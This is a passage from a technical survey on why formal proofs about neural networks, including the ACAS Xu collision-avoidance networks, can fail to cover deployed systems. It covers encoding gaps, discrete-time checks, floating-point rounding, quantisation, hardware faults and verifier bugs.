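The network receives (r + 4)/8 rather than r, so the verifier has to check inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If a programmer connects a sensor that reports feet, a car one metre from the centre produces an input of 0.91, which is outside the range the proof covers. Nearer the centre, the inputs fall inside the range, but the network responds to an offset more than three times the real one. In both cases, Ξ(f) is still true and the verifier's proof is still correct.

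Daggitt and colleagues built the Vehicle language and compiler to close the embedding gap. Users write Φ and the encoder once, in physical units. The compiler turns them into queries for the Marabou verifier, translates any counterexample back into metres, and exports the proved statement to the theorem prover Agda, where the user proves the step to Ψ. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if somebody retrains the network. Vehicle accepts only properties that Marabou can handle, which rules out nonlinear constraints. It also treats the network as a function on real numbers and can't check that the sensor reports metres.

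*CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) introduced a platform that passes a specification to several network verifiers, none of which handles every problem well alone. Users write the specification in WhyML, a language from conventional program verification. One specification can cover several networks and a whole dataset, whereas in the usual input format the robustness property for a single image takes a couple of thousand lines. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) compares this approach to the history of ordinary software verification, which moved from tools for simple properties to platforms that break a complex property into smaller ones. Cordeiro and colleagues write that Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine them, but that only Vehicle addresses the embedding gap.

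Neither tool generates Φ. For the car, someone found a condition on single outputs and proved that meeting it keeps the car on the road. Without such a proof, engineers can only list conditions that look sensible, and the field's best-known benchmark shows that these may provide little information about accidents.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a table of the best advice for each encounter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table takes up more than two gigabytes even after being thinned by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The designers therefore proposed replacing the table with 45 neural networks,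 which cut its size by a factor of about a thousand (Bak and Tran, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

Each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has its own network. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of the intruder and of the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship). It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

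The designers also wrote a set of open-loop properties. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine, while *UR4NNV* (2024) reports ten. The networks and properties became a standard test for verifiers, and Kaulen and colleagues still list ACAS Xu among the benchmarks of the 2025 open-loop competition.

Some of the properties fail, including one that restricts how a network may score "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it, one of them on at least 2.35% of the inputs the property covers. Neither a violation nor a proof that a property holds shows whether the aircraft would collide. After a violation, later advice may correct the error. And even when a network satisfies the property that rules out "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder straight ahead, the property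 doesn't specify which way to turn or for how long, and a second later a different network may take over and advise something else.

### Working backwards from near collisions

Bak and Tran studied whether the 45 networks together prevent near collisions, which they define as a horizontal separation below 500 feet with no vertical separation. Their assumptions made the simulated encounters easier for the system than real ones. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship keeps a constant speed and turns immediately at exactly the advised rate. Sensor noise or a slow pilot therefore cannot explain a near collision under these conditions.

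They changed the system in one respect to make the analysis practical. Before each evaluation, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, at first with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The networks then receive only finitely many different inputs. A computer can find the output for each by running the network, however large it is, without any reasoning about its neurons. The search goes backwards in time:

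1. Divide the near-collision states into cells. The first attempt had 4 for position, 11 and 12 for the speeds of the two aircraft, 240 for heading, 5 for the last command, and 2 for whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or converging vertically. Multiplied together, these make 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the exact set of states one second earlier from which the last command leads into it.
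3. Run the networks on every grid state in that set and keep those where the advice matches the command.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until there are none, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

The rounded system is safe if tracing backward from every cell eventually finds no earlier states. If a trace instead reaches beyond 60,760 feet, there is a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

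The first attempt usually found such a path in under a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft also came within 500 feet of each other.

In one case, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's straight track when the advice turns it back into the intruder's path. Average risk figures can hide such a case, because a system can cause some near collisions while preventing many more. In another case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The bearing input then jumps from −π to π, although the aircraft's relative position has barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause, which would make the failure partly a fault in the encoding e.

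Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a finer grid. The search then covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a near collision. The proof failed again between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and further refinement of the grid produced a near collision with the original networks at 964.1 feet per second.

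The proof covers only the system with rounding, so an operator would have to fly that version to benefit from it. Near a boundary between two advisories, the original networks may give different advice from the rounded version, so neither system over-approximates the other. Bak and Tran warn that the original may be unsafe even when the rounded system is safe. A counterexample found in the rounded system can be replayed on the original networks to check whether they fail too.

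Christensen and colleagues studied HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source collision-avoidance systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. They combine a network with a small table of the inputs on which it is wrong, so that together the two reproduce the system's original table at every grid point. In the best designs, the networks alone get at least 97% of the entries right. The guarantee covers only the grid points, so states between them need a further argument. An earlier study covered whole boxes of states, but only for aircraft at the same altitude and one pair of speeds. In both cases, matching the original table prevents collisions only if following that table would prevent them.

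Bak and Tran also measured how well simulation would have found the failures. They ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another hundred with the aircraft converging vertically. The same-altitude batches averaged 17.07 near collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The vertically converging batches averaged 0.07, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, roughly 93% of batches would contain none, so a team that ran a single batch would probably see nothing wrong.

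Simulation also missed the extreme cases. In its same-altitude failures, the ownship never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found a failure at 881.6. The simulated rates are a poor guide to how often accidents would happen, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles uniformly from the whole operating range, and real traffic would have a different mix of them.

Bak and Tran's method is fast partly because it leaves out sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay, all of which an earlier method can allow for. The earlier method took 227 processor hours to analyze the simpler HCAS at a single pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same speeds in about a minute, although its networks are larger.

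### Between one check and the next

Bak and Tran's analysis checks for near collisions only once a second, when the system issues new advice, so it can miss one that happens between checks. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet per second. If they are 1,200 feet apart at one check, they meet half a second later and are 1,200 feet apart again at the next check. The near-collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so they cross it in about 0.42 seconds. If the checks come at random moments relative to the crossing, about 58% of such crossings fall entirely between two checks.

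At any closing speed above 1,000 feet per second, the checks can miss even a path through the centre of the zone. They can miss shorter, off-centre paths at lower speeds. A path that passes 400 feet from the centre crosses only 2√(500² − 400²) = 600 feet of the zone, so the checks can miss it at any closing speed above 600 feet per second. The proof for an ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second covers intruders at up to 1,200, so it includes encounters this fast. The proof does not rule out a near collision between checks, though the calculation doesn't show that the rounded system ever produces one.

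Bak and Tran note that engineers could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states in the analysis. In a simple version for aircraft at the same altitude, every moment is within half a second of a check, and the separation can change by at most 1,200 feet in that time. A proof that the aircraft are at least 1,700 feet apart at every check would therefore show that they are at least 500 feet apart at all times. The 1,700-foot zone has more than eleven times the area of the 500-foot zone, so the search has more cells to examine, and a system that passes with the smaller zone may fail with the larger one.

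A coarse time step can also distort the motion. The discrete-time versions of the closed-loop competition's benchmarks use Euler's method, which moves the state in a straight line for the whole step. One benchmark is a cart on a spring with position x₁ and velocity x₂. Ignoring a small push from a rotating weight, its velocity changes at the rate −x₁, so x₁² + x₂² stays constant in the exact motion. An Euler step of length δ multiplies this quantity by 1 + δ², which is 1.25 for a half-second step. In these coordinates, the cart starts about 0.88 from the origin, and its entire goal region lies within 0.92 of the origin. After one Euler step the distance is already about 0.98, and it keeps growing, so the simulated cart never reaches the goal. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the cart reaches the goal within five seconds in continuous motion. Akinwande and colleagues, who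 use Euler steps, list the same requirement as not holding.

### Closed-loop tools and their time limits

Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of starting states. They bound the commands the network can give anywhere in that set, then compute a new set that contains every state the plant could reach by the next control step. They repeat the process from each new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the steps calculated. But each set also contains some states that the system can't reach, and this excess carries over and tends to grow with each step. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, can reduce the excess by tracking how later states depend on the starting state. This takes more computation, so CLIPPER does it only where a simpler calculation fails.

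*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which five tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks. Four of those tools attempted the same 12 again in 2026, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same verdicts, some reached faster. JuliaReach cut the time for a double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. No tool in either year could settle a spacecraft-docking benchmark whose speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA proved the requirement for a quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour.

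CLIPPER is the strongest tool in Akinwande and colleagues' own comparison, which uses discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold in those versions and solved every case that any other tool solved. Every tool, including CORA, failed on the discrete-time quadrotor. Akinwande and colleagues caution that performance in continuous time does not necessarily carry over to discrete time, because the closed loop behaves differently.

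Each of these proofs covers only a fixed period. In the car-following example, that period is the first five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. By the benchmark's equations, that car is then still slowing down from about 23 metres per second, so the proof does not cover the rest of the braking. If every possible final state lay inside the set of starting states, the same proof would apply to the next five seconds, and so on forever. That condition fails here because the starting set requires the car in front to be doing at least 32 metres per second.

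The time limit matters even more in VerticalCAS, a benchmark related to ACAS Xu in which nine networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. At the start, the intruder is about 130 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second checks. Vertical separation matters most when the aircraft lose horizontal separation, but a proof of this requirement ends 15 seconds before then.

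The VerticalCAS verdict also depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond. The full requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response to the advice, but tools that cannot handle all the choices may fix a rule for picking one. When the ownship is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the requirement for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but find a violation for one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach analysed only the middle choice, so its result for this case is "verified".

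Longer horizons take more computation because the calculation has to pass through the network at every control step. In one benchmark, a network must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, which means 500 evaluations. In 2026 only CORA proved that the network does this, and only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids this step-by-step calculation with proofs that hold for unlimited time and do not require analysing the network and the plant's motion together.

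## Rounding, order of operations and hardware

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that CORA and Marabou, like most verifiers, ignore rounding both in the networks they analyse and in their own calculations. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can invalidate a proof if the network's output comes close enough to violating the property. The size of these errors depends on software and hardware details that most proofs leave out.

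### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has the form s × 2ᵉ, where the significand s and the exponent e have a limited number of binary digits. The significand has 53 digits in double precision (64-bit) and 24 in single precision (32-bit, also known as FP32). The available numbers are therefore close together near zero and further apart at larger magnitudes. Just above 2⁵³, double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the default rounding rule changes 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³.

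Szász and colleagues use this number to show that addition depends on order:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both sums equal 1. In the first, the computer rounds away the 1 before it subtracts. The result also depends on precision, since (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A neuron may add thousands of products, and the software picks an order that makes the calculation fast. A graphics processor (GPU) typically splits a long sum into parts, computes them in parallel and combines the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists several reasons why the order may change between runs: a server may change its batch size (the number of inputs it processes together), the parts of a split sum may finish in a different sequence, the software may divide the work into blocks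 of a different size, and several GPUs may combine their results differently.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by using kernels, the low-level routines that carry out the sums, that add in the same order whatever the batch size. *DiFR* (2025) reports that these kernels give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same. Software for serving language models has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Variation is easier to avoid on an embedded controller than on a server because the controller usually processes one input at a time on fixed hardware, but a GPU may still combine partial sums in a varying order.

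### The network as a function of its environment

Szász and colleagues write the idealised network as f(x; θ), where θ is the weights and biases, and the deployed network as r(x; θ, E). The environment E includes the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order of operations. r has one output for each input if the order is always the same, but if the order varies between runs, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability.

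To restate the verification problem, suppose that the property holds when no output is negative, and let D be the set of inputs it covers. For a classifier, each output can be the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. For the idealised network, the problem is to prove that f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in D. For the deployed network, it becomes:

for every x in D that E can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

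Neither statement implies the other. The idealised network may violate the property only at inputs the computer cannot represent, or by so little that the computed output rounds to zero. Conversely, the deployed network may violate a property that the idealised network satisfies, because rounding pushes an output below zero.

A proof for one environment may not apply to another. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) cites an earlier study that ran the same program and network on 75 computers with x86 processors, the usual type in desktops and servers. The computers fell into as many as 26 groups with different outputs. Bak and Tran's search for near collisions ran the ACAS Xu networks on every grid input instead of reasoning about real numbers, but even that search strictly covers only environments that give the same advice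 as the computer they used.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the idealised network's output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up to account for rounding errors in their own calculations.

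The sum above shows why this isn't enough. In the first order, 2⁵³ + 1 lies between the neighbouring floating-point numbers 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so the interval after the subtraction is [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1, and both computed answers. In the second order, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a machine using the first order would produce. A verifier that uses the second order therefore bounds the exact sum correctly, but its bounds don't hold for that machine's output.

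Szász and colleagues prove that the same can happen in any environment that allows every order of addition. Interval bounds contain the deployed result if the machine always adds in one order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. More elaborate bound propagation methods have the same limitation, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it.

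When the order of additions varies, a verifier could look for the order that gives the smallest result and use it to compute its lower bound. Trying every order is impractical, since there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers in pairs. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the best order is NP-hard, as a very similar problem is, but they have not proved it.

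A verifier can avoid this search by accepting looser bounds. Murray uses a standard result for a sum of n products. Whatever the order, and apart from a minute term for numbers very close to zero, the rounding error is at most

γₙ × (the sum of the products' absolute values), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The bound takes almost no time to compute. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound when the order of operations varies, and Murray's method makes substantial progress towards one. However, the method's computer-checked proof assumes one fixed order, and Murray leaves to future work both hardware-specific kernels and operations that chips fuse into a single step.

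One can also analyse the program that implements the network, including each floating-point operation in the order it runs. General-purpose program verifiers can do this, but only for small networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks, and none correctly proved more than 76 properties. ESBMC, one of the two that reached 76, ran out of time or memory on 750 tasks.

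### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Szász and colleagues tested whether existing verifiers are practically sound by making five modified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each version classifies normally in some environments and wrongly in others. The behaviour of two versions depends on numerical precision, and that of the other three depends on the order of operations. In every test, a version classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly.

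They ran the three order-dependent versions in eight environments, covering every combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). In PyTorch on the GPU, one version scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% in batches of ten. On the CPU, the same version scored 0.11% at both batch sizes in PyTorch, but in Flux it scored 98.11% on single images and 0.11% in batches of ten. A second version failed only in Flux on the GPU with single images. The third, designed to be the hardest for verifiers, classified normally in all eight environments.

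Szász and colleagues then gave the modified networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, using the first 100 test images. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-dependent version, and four detected the next. None detected the hardest one or the version that responds to precision. All eight verifiers were therefore practically unsound, including some whose developers had taken care over floating-point error.

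The two complete failures differ in practical importance. In the precision test, the verifier worked at one precision and the network misbehaved at another, so an engineer who knows the deployed format can avoid the mismatch by using a verifier that follows it. The hardest order-dependent version never misbehaved in the tested environments. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure because listing all the orders a complex environment might use is very hard. That standard is reasonable for a network from an untrusted supplier, but it may be too strict for a controller that runs on fixed software and hardware.

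In an earlier attack, described in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) targeted trained networks without changing them. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier MIPVerify could only just verify that the network was robust around it, then searched the verified region for an image that the deployed network classified differently. The attack worked because MIPVerify did not model the network's rounding. It needed separate images for each way of computing the network's convolutions in PyTorch.

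Zombori and colleagues (2021) instead exploited numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver, which can make the verifier wrong even about the idealised network. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it caused errors in three of the verifier configurations they tested but did not affect verifiers that use only bound propagation. The networks that Szász and colleagues built themselves can make a verifier's result wrong for the deployed network even when it is correct for the idealised one.

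### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

These experiments show what an attacker can do, but most engineers are not trying to deceive their own verifier. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers with a certifier that computes in exact fractions and therefore makes no rounding errors itself. It approves an input x if

m(x) > L·ε,

where the margin m(x) is the winning score minus a competing score, ε is the radius of the region around x, and L limits how fast the margin can change. The check has to hold for every competing label. L is usually an overestimate, which might have left enough room to absorb the deployed network's rounding.

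Murray found that rounding can make a certificate false. A search over single-precision inputs found 30 false certificates for each network, but only for radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found none. Murray then deliberately altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, which reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. With these weights, the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for MNIST and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it never examines their rounding. The search may have missed some false certificates.

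To make the check sound for the deployed network, Murray subtracts two rounding terms from the margin:

m(x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

The computed margin at x may be wrong by up to E₁, and the margin elsewhere in the region by up to E₂. Suppose, for example, that each score is a sum of 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to at most 100, and that the earlier layers are exact. In single precision, γₙ is about 0.00006, so a score may be wrong by up to 0.006 and a margin, which involves two scores, by up to 0.012. If L = 5 and ε = 0.3, then L·ε = 1.5, and allowing for both margin errors raises the required margin from 1.5 to 1.524. An input with a margin of 2 still passes, but one with a margin of 1.52 passes only the original check. In 16-bit half precision, u is 2⁻¹¹ and, by the same formula, each margin may be wrong by up to about 126, so no realistic input passes.

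In single precision, allowing for rounding lowered the share of certified test images from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from an additional double-precision run raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. In half precision, Murray's certifier certified no images. The bounds assume the worst case at every layer, so an image can lose its certificate even if rounding would not change the network's answer.

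Direct measurements suggest that running a classifier on different software seldom changes its decisions in single precision. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for use with several common software packages. All 34 converted models that kept strict single precision made the same decisions as the originals on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences, and no score moved by more than 0.0045. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small classifier on one processor with two sets of kernels. The single-precision outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, but no label changed.

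Test images with small margins are rare, however, and typical differences are a poor guide to the largest ones. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that variation in the order of addition on a GPU can be enough to make a network misclassify an unaltered input close to a decision boundary. It also finds that ignoring such effects can overstate measured robustness by up to 4.6%. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compares a CPU and a GPU on 25,820 inputs that researchers had altered in ways that changed the classifier's answer. The median difference in scores was about 0.0000014, but the largest was 1.19, and the two devices disagreed on 26 inputs.

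A numerical difference matters only relative to the margin. AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structures of molecules, generates several candidates and ranks them by score. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that when the system ran on a different platform in tests, its scores typically moved by between 27% and 55% of the margin, and a different candidate came first in 18.0% to 22.3% of predictions.

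Feedback can also enlarge a small difference. A language model adds each word it generates to its input, so one changed word may redirect the rest of the answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran a language model on competition mathematics problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but did not vary in single precision.

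A controller's output also feeds back into its input, through the plant. If each step multiplies the old error by at most 1.1 and rounding adds 10⁻⁶, the accumulated error after 50 steps is at most about 0.001, which most safety margins can absorb. This bound holds only while the command varies smoothly with the input. If a network scores a left turn and a right turn almost equally, even a tiny rounding error may switch the command from one turn to the other.

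### Quantised networks

Many embedded systems use quantised networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small integers to save memory and time. In the common INT8 format, software divides each value by a scale and rounds the result to one of 256 integers. It then multiplies and adds the integers, rescales the total and rounds again for the next layer.

Integer addition gives the same total in any order if nothing overflows. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra prove that a 32-bit total cannot overflow when adding up to 131,072 products of 8-bit integers, far more than the networks they tested require. They ran two INT8 image classifiers on two ARM processors, a type common in phones and embedded devices. The two processors use different instructions for the multiplications, but each classifier produced identical outputs on both for all 500 test images.

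Some x86 processors lose this advantage. One of their instructions adds products in pairs and caps each sum at 32,767. For instance, it returns 32,767 for 200 × 90 + 210 × 90, which is actually 36,900. The order matters again because the way the software pairs the products affects which sums are capped. Newer x86 processors have an instruction that avoids the problem.

Rescaling is another source of differences. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one INT8 image classifier with the same scales on several devices. Two devices with the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000 test images, while four pairs with different kernels agreed on 958 to 965. In single precision, every pair agreed on all 1,000. Shin attributes the disagreements to the rescaling and rounding that follow the exact integer sum. The identical results on ARM are compatible with this explanation if the kernels in that test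 all rescaled and rounded in the same way.

A proof about the original network does not carry over to its quantised version, even when every device gives the same output. In the ARM test, quantisation changed the label of 40 of 500 images for one classifier and 34 for the other. Rane found that INT8 conversions of image classifiers changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions even when overall accuracy stayed almost the same. One conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones, which would barely change the accuracy measured in a test.

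In Rane's tests, the original network gave one photograph a probability of 0.14 of being a golden retriever and 0.12 of being a cocker spaniel. The margin between the scores behind these probabilities was ln(0.14/0.12), or about 0.15. The single-precision conversions moved each score by at most 0.0045, so they could change the margin by no more than 0.009. An INT8 conversion changed it by about 0.44, giving cocker spaniel a probability of 0.16 and golden retriever 0.12.

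The scales also depend on the sample of inputs engineers use to set them. Two INT8 versions of the same network, built with different samples of 256 images, disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. A proof therefore has to cover the exact quantised version deployed on the device, including its scales and rounding. This is the approach used for fixed-point controllers with a proved error bound.

Rane also proposes a quick test in which engineers pick the 200 inputs with the smallest margins from a separate pool before converting a network, then reject any conversion that changes a decision on one of them. The test rejected all 40 image-classifier versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the main test set. It is a sensible check on a conversion, but 200 inputs cannot establish a property for a whole region.

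### Hardware faults

Every bound on rounding holds only if the hardware works correctly and the weights in memory are the ones the verifier analysed. Radiation or a failing component can flip a bit, and the error may be far larger than any rounding error. Flipping the last bit of the single-precision weight 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, but flipping the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The damage is more limited in INT8, where a single flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, or half of its range.

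Verifying a network separately for every possible bit flip would take a lot of computation. Each ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases, or 425,760 bits in single precision. All 45 networks together have about 19 million bits, and each would need its own proof. These proofs would still not cover faults that affect several bits or the processor's arithmetic. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit in a stored weight, but it cannot correct multiplication errors in the processor.

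Another protection is to run the same network on two units and compare the results. Shin points out that quantisation makes this harder in cars, where engineers often choose different kinds of processor for the two units. Two fault-free units with different integer kernels gave different answers for about 4% of the test images. If this rate held for a system that makes ten decisions a second, an exact comparison would raise a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average. Using the same kernel in both units removes these alarms, but a defect in that kernel could then produce the same wrong answer in both.

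When the output is a number, such as an acceleration, the comparison can allow a small difference of up to τ. Faults that change the command by less than τ then go undetected, but if one of the two units is correct, any accepted command is within τ of the correct one. A closed-loop proof covers these commands if its disturbance set includes an additional command error of up to τ.

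## Errors in verifiers, exporters and compilers

A soundness theorem covers a verification algorithm, but the program that implements the algorithm may have bugs. Whether a proof applies to the deployed network also depends on the exporter, which writes the trained network to a file, and the compiler or inference engine, which turns that file into calculations on a particular chip.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

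When a verifier reports that a property holds and nobody can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the verdict is right. In the 2023 open-loop competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of neural network that processes images, and no other entrant could refute any of the results. The organisers later found that the results were unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

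Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe a test that avoids this difficulty by using networks with known counterexamples. They made each network as follows:

1. Generate random inputs with random labels, and surround each with a region that extends 0.2 or 0.5 in every variable. For half of the inputs, choose a point close to a corner of the region as the planted counterexample.
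2. Train the network to misclassify the planted points by a small margin. The training stops rewarding a larger margin once the wrong label's score leads by 0.01, because larger margins make the points easier to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to classify the rest of each region correctly. An attack program searches for misclassified inputs, and the network trains on what it finds. Fixing one such input can undo an earlier fix, so the training reuses the attacks from the last 300 rounds.
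4. Attack the finished network much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second attack program. Discard any planted counterexample whose region no longer withstands attack.

Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, 206 survived the last step. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted points averaged only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a correctly classified input. Each network also had ten ordinary inputs, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

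Three of the verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN, which won the open-loop competition in 2025 and 2026, reported proofs of all ten false properties of two networks with average-pooling layers in one of its two modes. NeuralSAT did the same. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 29 of 30 false properties of two vision transformers and a network with a smooth activation function. Marabou's developers suspected a bug in how it interacts with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

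The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average at each position. auto_LiRPA's calculation for these layers was valid only if the stride, the distance the window moves each time, equalled the window size, and it gave no warning when they differed. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct if they share code.

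No verifier made a false claim about the 16 networks that used only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims about any network, although neither could handle the transformers. But a verifier that runs out of time also makes no false claim. PyRAT proved only a quarter of the ordinary properties of the simplest convolutional networks, so it reached few verdicts that could have been wrong. The networks are also tiny, with at most 75 input variables.

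### How the competition decides who is right

The organisers of the open-loop competition usually don't know the correct answers. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when tools disagreed in 2025, the tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample. The organisers ran the network on that input in ONNX Runtime, a widely used inference engine, and ignored the output the tool had reported. If the counterexample was valid, every tool that claimed to have proved the property lost 150 points. If no tool found a valid counterexample, each tool that reported a proof received 10 points.

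This rule can credit many unproved results, as SobolBox shows. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds would rule out a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The 2025 organisers still accepted 1,122 of them as correct, more than the 1,074 they accepted from PyRAT. Many of the properties are probably true, but SobolBox had not proved any of them. Under this scoring, a tool that guesses "holds" gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are accepted.

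The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition a second time with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which made more counterexamples count as valid. Incorrect results rose from two to 20 for CORA, from five to 17 for NeuralSAT, from none to 19 for NNV and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. Each tool's accepted proofs fell by as many as its incorrect results rose.

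Some of those proofs may have been correct, because allowing a tolerance changes the property being checked. Suppose a property requires an output below 1 and the true maximum is 0.9999999. A proof of the property is correct, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ makes the maximum count as a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter rule. A counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. It refutes other tools' proofs only if the output violates the property exactly. A tool whose counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but other tools are not penalised. Using a fixed runtime makes close cases reproducible, though the result still depends on how that runtime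 rounds.

Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had incorrect results in the main track. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes at least partly to a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT ten and SobolBox two, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each. These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not give a rate of false proofs.

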